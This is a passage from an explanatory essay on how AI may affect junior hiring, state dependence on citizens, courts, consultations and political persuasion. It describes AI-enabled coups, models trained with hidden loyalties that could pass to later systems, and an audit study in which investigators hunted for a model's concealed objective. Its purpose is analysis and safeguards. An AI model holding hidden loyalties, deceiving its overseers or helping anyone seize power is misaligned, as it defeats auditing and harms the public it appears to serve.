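The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Federal Reserve researchers estimated that remote work could explain up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026).

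Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work and found that it reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They think the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and advertisements.

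Because the correlation is so high, comparing occupations is unlikely to settle the question. The two causes may also work together. Firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, and Forked Lightning suggests that remote work had already put routine office tasks into machine-readable form.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying the firms and workers who actually use AI. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI. Infobae reports that the economist Anders Humlum told NPR that the firms spending most on AI subscriptions are also hiring most. AI may help these firms grow, or they may be able to afford the subscriptions and new staff because they were already growing.

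None of these studies tests the long-run models, which are about the average wage and labour share of a whole economy. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so a healthy job market in 2026 is consistent with both that scenario and business as usual.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. The last stage is slow because firms have to reorganise their work, and in risky fields they also have to show that a system is safe. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and production around electric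 motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and more of their work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

In Korinek and Suh's terms, this is a prediction that people will keep doing many tasks and that investment will have time to keep up with automation. If it is right, wages could keep rising.

Early adoption figures give it some support. Employ America reports that only 3.7% of US firms said they used AI in the Census Bureau's business survey in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. Workplace use has since spread. But the survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or AI handles most of the firm's work, so it is weak evidence of how many tasks firms have automated.

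Counting the firms that use AI can also make adoption look slower than it is, because employees can start using it before their employer does. An office worker can open an AI model in a browser, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric motors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of US workers used AI. Firms' median monthly spending on AI per employee has doubled since the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

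Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms might adopt AI faster than they did earlier technologies, because a firm can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing and avoid many of the taxes and rules that apply to human employees. In Restrepo's model, adoption could also be uneven, with firms experimenting for years and then automating a task as soon as a method succeeds. Adoption could therefore look slow in national averages even while one occupation changes suddenly.

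The evidence from 2026 mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy as a whole. There is still no sign of widespread job loss, and Fairlie and Wu note that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expected more displacement by now. The evidence on young workers is less reassuring, since the gap in exposed occupations grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year workplace use of AI was widespread enough to detect an effect on graduates, and they warn that later graduates could be hit harder.

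The speed of adoption affects workers even if the end point is the same. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could benefit workers significantly, although the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output. But slow adoption protects wages permanently only if some valuable work stays with people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will, but their argument depends on firms and regulators continuing to want human supervision even when it costs more than doing without it.

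## Why states might need their citizens less

Governments, like employers, depend on people's work. They tax wages and hire people as soldiers, police officers and officials. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people, who could in principle refuse it. Ball works on a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, and was giving his own views. If he is right, automation could weaken people's leverage over both the state and their employers, even in a country that replaced every lost wage with a public payment.

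### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in roughly 85% of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. A government that impoverishes its workers therefore loses much of its own revenue. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from wages. A strike that halves wages for a year costs it at least 40. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and only 10 units come from wages, the same strike costs about 5, and the government can wait for it to end.

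Paying tax also seems to make people ask for more in return. Jonathan Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a property tax campaign in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a Congolese city where most people had never paid formal taxes. Residents of those neighbourhoods became about five percentage points more likely to attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when a tax declines. People who have voted and complained for generations may well carry on after their tax bills shrink.

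Rulers also need soldiers and police officers who follow orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that spring, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed at least several hundred people. Soldiers' consciences protect the public only when so many soldiers might refuse that a ruler can't rely on finding enough who will obey. No state can yet police a city with armed drones and robots, but a ruler who could would need the loyalty of far fewer people, mainly those who control and maintain the machines.

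Officials can refuse more quietly. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in his safe and did nothing. Software that selects tax audits would have processed the list unless its designers had built it to reject such requests. Officials can also leak documents, ask for orders in writing or work slowly, and a leader who wants to break the law has to worry about all these forms of resistance.

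Governments already use AI in some of this work. The first law written entirely by AI appeared in Brazil in 2023, and within a year the French government had built its own model to help with parliamentary work, according to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). People still had to vote for the Brazilian law. According to The Decoder's *Study warns*, Kulveit and colleagues expect states to go further because of competition with other countries, more efficient administration and a desire for more control. Only the desire for control involves a ruler who wants to be independent of the public.

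Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. The Soviet Union under Stalin needed many workers and soldiers, yet it sent millions of people to labour camps. Slave owners also mistreated people whose labour they depended on. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold their cooperation together, which is hard without free unions, private communication or some other way to organise before the police find out.

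### Oil states as a test

Some governments already manage without much tax from their citizens. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state funded mainly by income from resources such as oil. If the argument about taxes is right, these states should be less answerable to their people.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, inside and outside the Middle East. It found some evidence for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it makes countries rich without moving people into the industrial and service jobs in which they tend to organise.

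However, oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tried to account for this by following countries over much longer periods and testing whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such pattern, and many of their results suggested that countries became more democratic instead.

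Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a change in who received the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries or took a larger share. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies after that. Anar Ahmadov's review of 29 studies, *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014), also found a negative relationship between oil and democracy overall, but its strength varied between regions.

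Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power once the state controls the income. There is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is also an established democracy, so the oil findings are a weaker warning for it than for a country whose ruler already faces few checks.

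### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago extends the comparison to AI, arguing that states and companies that earn their income from AI would have less reason to invest in people because they would get little back. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a girl's education and later collects an extra $150,000 in tax because she earns more. It gains $50,000, whether or not anyone in the government cares about her. If AI does the work she trained for and the extra tax falls to $20,000, the government loses $80,000. It then has no financial reason to educate her, though it may still pay for her schooling because voters insist or because ministers value education for its own sake.

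AI income would differ from oil income in several ways.

| | Oil income | AI income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives it first? | Often the state, through a national company or royalties | Mostly private companies |
| Can it move abroad? | The oil can't | Profits can, and new data centres can go elsewhere |
| Does it replace the country's other workers? | Mostly not | Possibly most of them |
| Does it replace soldiers and officials? | No, it pays for more of them | Possibly |

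In the last two rows, AI looks worse than oil, because an oil-rich king still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and some of them may turn against him.

The first two rows complicate Drago's argument. A government that lives on taxes from a few AI companies could come to depend on those companies, which could threaten to leave. Most countries might receive little AI income. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for digital technologies, notes that a small number of companies and countries control most of the computing infrastructure, talent and data for the most advanced AI. A country that bought its AI from abroad would be more like an oil importer than like Saudi Arabia, and could lose taxes on wages without gaining anything to replace them.

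The Gulf monarchies are probably the closest thing to Drago's scenario today, because foreigners do most of the private-sector work there. Their governments still provide citizens with health care, schooling and many public jobs, so a state can look after people whose labour it barely needs. But these countries are unusually rich for their number of citizens, and the citizens have little say in how they are governed. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

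### Seizing power with AI

The intelligence curse doesn't require anyone to plan it, but a small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, points out that people who seize power have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. Advanced AI could take the helpers' place. The paper identifies three things that would make such a coup easier: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

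A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's instructions. This might look like ordinary modernisation, since governments expect subordinates to obey. But a human officer can refuse an order they judge illegal, whereas an AI system might carry it out unless its designers had given it a higher duty, such as following the constitution.

Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. Someone with enough control over training could produce a system that appears to serve everyone but favours one person when it matters. If developers then used this system to help build later systems, the loyalty could spread to those systems.

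To test whether outsiders could find a hidden goal, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to investigate it, as described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three teams discovered the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The goal had nothing to do with politics, and the teams knew there was something to look for, so a hidden loyalty in a widely used product might be harder to catch.

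Exclusive access to advanced AI would give a few company leaders or officials abilities that nobody else could match, for example in strategy, cyber operations or weapons development. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another. A lead of a few months is too short to dominate anyone at the current pace of progress, but it could be long enough if AI sped up AI research. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of today's progress.

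How soon this might happen is very uncertain, and the two estimates given here are personal judgements. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson put the chance of an "intelligence explosion", meaning extremely rapid advances in AI capability, at perhaps 50% within five years. According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence, or AI far better than people at almost everything, could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano's main worry is that nobody would control such a system.

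*AI-enabled power grabs*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also describes "autocratisation", a way to seize power without a military coup. Leaders who already hold office use AI to undermine their challengers, for instance through better surveillance and law enforcement. Each step could have a respectable reason, such as catching criminals, so voters and judges might find it harder to say when the government had gone too far than they would after a coup.

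Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the case for this danger rests on past coups and forecasts of AI's capabilities. The forecasts could easily be wrong about timing. The claim that AI could make coups easier by reducing the number of people needed is more robust, because a plot that needs ten people is easier to keep secret than one that needs 10,000.

### An estimate of 23%

Power is still far from fully concentrated. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns even 1%. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses "extreme" only for a future in which one actor or a small group severely disempowers most people and the new order becomes entrenched.

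*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The overall chance of reaching this future with both assumptions holding is therefore lower. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both would hold would put it at about 11.5%.

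Most of the estimated risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company leader, apparently acting without a government, add up to about 8%. This figure is lower mainly because a company's government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

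The numbers rest largely on judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and says they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Small changes in such inputs can make a large difference. If a route requires three steps and each has a 60% chance, the whole route has a chance of about 22%. At 40% for each step, the chance is about 6%.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to estimates of this kind. Its authors, who have long criticised predictions of environmental catastrophe, want people to examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims. Splitting the 23% into routes partly meets that demand, because a critic can challenge each route separately, but the numbers are still guesses. The Delphi panel's 18% for power centralisation doesn't confirm them, since those experts were judging a broader risk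 over only five years.

The ranking of routes is more useful than the total. If heads of government pose most of the danger, a rule that restrains only AI companies would not address most of it, and giving the state control of advanced AI could increase it.

### Surveillance in China

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a government against its own people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined data on facial-recognition contracts with records of local unrest. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

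It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protests, because the places that bought most may have differed in other ways. The researchers so used changes in the weather, which affects how many people protest. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places that had already bought more of the technology. The firms that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both the government and commercial customers. Political control and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the common hope that repression would hold back a country's technology.

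Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) studied Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments then spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers have to keep everyone fairly content until they can identify their opponents, after which they need only arrest them. Citizens can therefore lose influence over a state that still needs their work and taxes.

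Surveillance AI is spreading beyond China. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Chinese exports of other advanced technologies did not follow this pattern.

News reports are an imperfect record of protest, because a government that prevents unrest may also keep it out of the news. The systems in these studies were also much simpler than today's AI, and they helped police officers without replacing them. China was a one-party state long before it had facial recognition. The research is therefore good evidence that AI helps existing autocracies keep control, but weak evidence about its effect on a strong democracy.

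### Could citizens keep power without being needed?

The treatment of retired people is a good reason to doubt the whole argument. Retired people do little paid work, do not serve in the army and usually pay less tax than workers, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. If everyone were in the same position, elections might protect them just as well.

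However, pensioners get help from people the state still needs. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Officials count the votes, and soldiers accept the result. No country has ever had almost its entire adult population in the pensioners' position, so their success doesn't show what would happen if one did.

Elections could also continue while voters decide very little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a United States in which people are getting rich and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what people hear and believe. Voters might not notice how little power they had until they wanted something the oligarchs refused to give them.

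Dean Ball doubts that constitutions alone can prevent this. He takes the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who thought that written limits on power would fail unless each part of the government had the means and the motive to resist the others. Ball wants to preserve this kind of balance, in which no one company, official or small group can dominate the rest. But a constitution also helps rivals act together against violations by defining what counts as one.

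Competition among the powerful could protect citizens even if their labour had lost its value. Courts, regional governments, generals and several AI companies may all have reasons to stop a president from taking everything. But rivals don't necessarily share what they win with citizens. The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 were mostly protecting themselves, although some of its protections later spread to other people. A few AI companies and a government could also agree to divide power among themselves.

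Broad ownership of AI would give people an income that doesn't depend on wages. In The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that public money paid for much of the early research behind AI, yet the public holds no stake in the profits. Alaska has paid its residents a similar income since 1982, through a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money without the legislature's approval. A stake in AI would therefore preserve people's influence only if it came with voting rights that a government could not easily take away.

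Such arrangements are probably easier to win while people still have bargaining power. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, thinks the progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy of the 1950s and 1960s would very likely have contained the harm from AI. Nobody can test that, but Norway's experience also suggests a country does better if its institutions are strong before the money arrives.

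In November 2026, for example, Californians rejected a one-off 5% tax on billionaires after opponents spent $378 million against it, according to The Jakarta Post. The spending may not have decided the result, since voters could have had their own doubts about the tax. Even so, wealthy people paid for a very large campaign when most income still went to workers. If AI shifted much more income to owners, they could afford more such campaigns.

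### Safeguards and their limits

Most proposed safeguards try to replace the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials provided. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems in governments and armies to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. They also want auditors to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and several independent parties to have access to the most powerful capabilities.

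An AI that follows the law would have been useful in the IRS under Nixon, whose request was plainly improper. It would help less against a leader who controls the legislature and can change the law first. In a constitutional crisis, two officials may both claim to be the lawful president, and someone has to decide whose claim the AI should accept. Anyone who can retrain the AI can also remove its requirement to follow the law, so that requirement needs protection from the people who run the AI as well as from outsiders.

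Audits face a similar access problem. Only the team without access to the model's internals or training data failed in the exercise by Marks and colleagues. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such material secret, and armies have military reasons. Dean Ball proposes a more limited form of openness, under which people could trace high-stakes AI actions to a responsible person or organisation. He adds that any such system needs strong privacy protection, because a complete record of who used AI for what would be a powerful surveillance tool.

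Another way to spread capabilities is to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems. Hadshar supports this idea, according to Qureshi's summary of the interview. A parliament could then examine thousands of government contracts for signs of abuse, and a court could keep up with a ministry that files documents written by AI. But if every branch bought its AI from the same company, a hidden loyalty in that AI could affect all of them. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* accepts that independent judges may choose their own AI tools, but similarly warns against one dominant product that a large technology company builds and runs for the whole judiciary.

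Developers could go further and publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone running a model on one computer would still be far less powerful than a company that can run millions of copies, so the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, is too confident when it says that open-weight models prevent power concentration. Publishing a model also gives it to criminals, and the think tank says that strong defences against misuse are required. Ball thinks that a world in which any individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people would not have the right balance of power either.

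A government could also keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most by requiring a human decision before the state arrests someone or uses force. This would be expensive, and a country that feared a faster enemy might abandon the requirement, at least in its army. The people making these decisions would also have to judge cases themselves, not just approve a computer's advice. A police officer who approves 500 arrests a day on that advice is unlikely to notice a politically motivated one, and officials in the benefits office who only reviewed drafts gradually lost the ability to judge difficult cases.

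## Public debate, culture and overloaded institutions

Citizens influence a state partly through what they tell it when they vote, sue, appeal and comment on proposed laws. They also talk to one another about what to ask for. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can damage this process even if every model behaves well. They call this danger sociopolitical risk and define it as a threat to collective self-determination, meaning a society's capacity to express its interests and realise them through institutions.

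The paper describes government as a loop. Citizens send in demands, institutions turn them into decisions, and the published decisions show citizens what to contest next. The conference abstract names three ways AI could break the loop. Floods of input could paralyse agencies, a few companies could control infrastructure that governments depend on, and public debate could narrow into artificial agreement.

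Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, depends on AI replacing people, whereas sociopolitical risk can arise with present systems, which mostly help people do things they already did. If that is right, some effects should already be visible.

### More cases than an office can decide

Suppose a benefits office can decide 1,000 cases a week and receives 1,200. Its backlog grows by 200 each week, so after a year 10,400 people are waiting. A new claimant then waits more than ten weeks before anyone opens the file. This can happen even if every claim is legitimate.

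Spare capacity matters as much as the size of the increase. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 claims a week. If it usually receives 800, it can absorb a 20% rise, to 960. If it already receives 1,000, the same rise brings the total to 1,200, and officials can keep up only by spending a sixth less time on each claim. Longer documents also reduce the number of claims an office can handle. If claims written with AI take 25% longer to process, the same officials can decide only 800 a week.

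The effort of writing used to limit demand on institutions. It also showed them something about the writer, because a long, careful letter suggested that the writer cared about the subject. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, a later working draft) points out that checking identities does not restore this information. A letter from a real citizen can still reveal much less than it once did about how strongly that citizen feels.

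Their main example of an office flooded with requests comes from the aftermath of the 2020 US election. Activists sent local election offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. The case shows how easily a small group can overwhelm an office, but it did not involve AI, so it doesn't show what effect AI has.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

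*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for roughly 11% of cases. In the 2025 financial year they accounted for 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, nearly double the earlier average number, according to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million filings and found almost the same rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

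These cases also generate more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of each case. By mid-2025 the total from self-represented cases was 158% higher per court than before AI, and the cases were not ending any sooner. A judge in Washington state told Law360, in *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, that people who might once have filed one or two motions "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten lawsuit had failed. Three months later he returned with help from ChatGPT and Claude and made 50 additional filings. Clerks had to process all of them before the judge dismissed the case and ordered staff to shred anything else he sent.

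Some of Shah and Levy's results suggest that AI caused the increase, though they do not claim to have proved it. Growth was concentrated in cases that depend on a clear written account of events, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, and was absent from patent and securities fraud cases. They also ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

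Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers economic hardship as a rival explanation. People who fall behind on their debts end up in debt disputes and can't afford lawyers, whereas patent holders usually can, so hardship would produce the same pattern. The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although it steepened in 2024 and 2025. The response also criticises the detection software because the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not include legal text.

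Their own sample partly answers that criticism. The software wrongly flagged only one of the 800 complaints in it from before the AI period, all of them legal text. The test doesn't measure how much AI text the software misses, so 18% may well be too low.

The last major recession should help to separate the two explanations, but sources disagree about how self-represented filings changed around that time. Georgetown Law reports that they rose 42% between 2008 and 2012. Data from the federal courts' administrative office show a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Shah and Levy cite research that found a stable share of about 11% throughout. These figures probably cover different kinds of case. The increase Cohen-Sasson found remained after adjustments for earlier trends, so AI probably contributed, but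 nobody has established how much.

More lawsuits are not necessarily harmful. Georgetown Law notes that, in Shah and Levy's data, people without lawyers now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more often than before ChatGPT. If more people with good claims can reach a court, the backlog is mainly a reason to appoint more judges. Cases brought by parties with lawyers also rose by nearly 8% between 2020 and 2025, and companies use AI to file debt claims in bulk in state courts. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of other civil cases filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

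The danger is greater if courts respond by shutting people out. In October 2026 Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to introduce complicated forms, fees for faster treatment or AI systems that decide what officials read first. Forms and fees favour people with time and money, and a biased AI system could silence some groups without anyone noticing.

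### Public consultations

Consultations are easier to flood than courts, because commenting is usually free. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal internet rules. The New York attorney general's 2021 investigation, *Fake Comments*, found that nearly 18 million were fake, including over 7.7 million from one college student. This happened before modern language models, and many of the fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases.

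AI removes that clue. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Max Weiss, then also a student, described sending 1,001 AI-written comments to a consultation on Idaho's health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments. People he asked to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. His test shows that AI-written comments can outnumber human ones in a consultation, but not how often this happens.

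Agencies can reduce the problem if they stop measuring public opinion by the number of letters they receive. In a working draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend panels of randomly selected citizens and platforms where people vote on short statements. Extra letters have no effect on a panel, but online voting still needs a way to confirm that each participant is a real person, preferably without revealing who they are.

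### Renting AI from a few suppliers

Most countries can't train the most advanced models, so their governments have to rent them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this "rentership" and compare it to reliance on SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows immediately that it is under pressure, but an AI developer's influence can be less obvious. The developer sets rules for what its model refuses to do and how it discusses sensitive subjects, and those rules still apply when a ministry rents the model.

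Suppose a health ministry asks a foreign model to summarise the arguments about assisted dying. If the model treats one position as the sensible default, the summary could influence a law even though no voter in that country chose that default. Censors can also use the methods that shape a model's answers. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), which describes their work, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann warn that the techniques that stop a model from helping to build a bomb can also stop it from answering legitimate questions about history or politics.

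Governments can often change a model's instructions or train it further. According to the working draft, this limits the problem to institutions that lack the skill or authority to do so. Countries could also adapt an open-weight model together, but they would still depend on a few chip makers, and someone would have to choose the group's values. Experiments in which representative groups of citizens drafted a model's rules are encouraging, because the resulting models were about as safe as models with the developer's rules and showed less bias.

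The dependence on a few suppliers already exists. That their default rules change what governments decide is still mostly an argument.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people who persuade others for a living or for sport. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

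| Persuader | Who they were | Change in agreement compared with control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
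| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI | About 13 points |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

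Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very bad at noticing a persuader's false claims. Voters are therefore unlikely to filter them out, so accuracy depends largely on the developers and on whoever writes the instructions.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donating part of £1 is a small decision, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether canvassers would do better in person than by text.

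*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Instructing models to use facts and training them to persuade increased their persuasiveness much more than tailoring messages to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### Why a laboratory effect need not change an election

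Most of the persuasive effect fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. There was no detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months.

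Campaigns also have to get people to talk to the chatbot. Suppose a town has 100,000 voters, and 5,000 of them agree to a long political conversation with it. If the conversation changes the vote of four in every 100, the campaign gains 200 votes. If the effect then fades as much as in the follow-up, only about 30 of those votes are left by election day. A campaign could avoid most of this loss by waiting until the last week, but so could its opponent, and the two effects might largely cancel out.

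People are probably harder to sway on a familiar candidate than on a policy they have rarely thought about. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots shortly before real elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. These survey experiments measured what people said, not how they voted. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on ordinary campaigning and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero.

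There is much less evidence from actual elections. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Biden won the state's primary easily, but nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. However, Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and its figure can't include private conversations with chatbots.

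These observations suggest that AI did not decide the 2024 elections, but they are a poor guide to later ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, and note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect that fades after a single one, and nobody would need to persuade these people to start talking. The companies that decide which positions their models argue for could then have more influence than any campaign that uses those models.

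### Do people's ideas become more alike?

AI can influence debate even when it isn't used to persuade, because people use it to find ideas and words. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and better written, especially if the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories were also more similar to one another, so a choice that made sense for each writer left the collection less varied.

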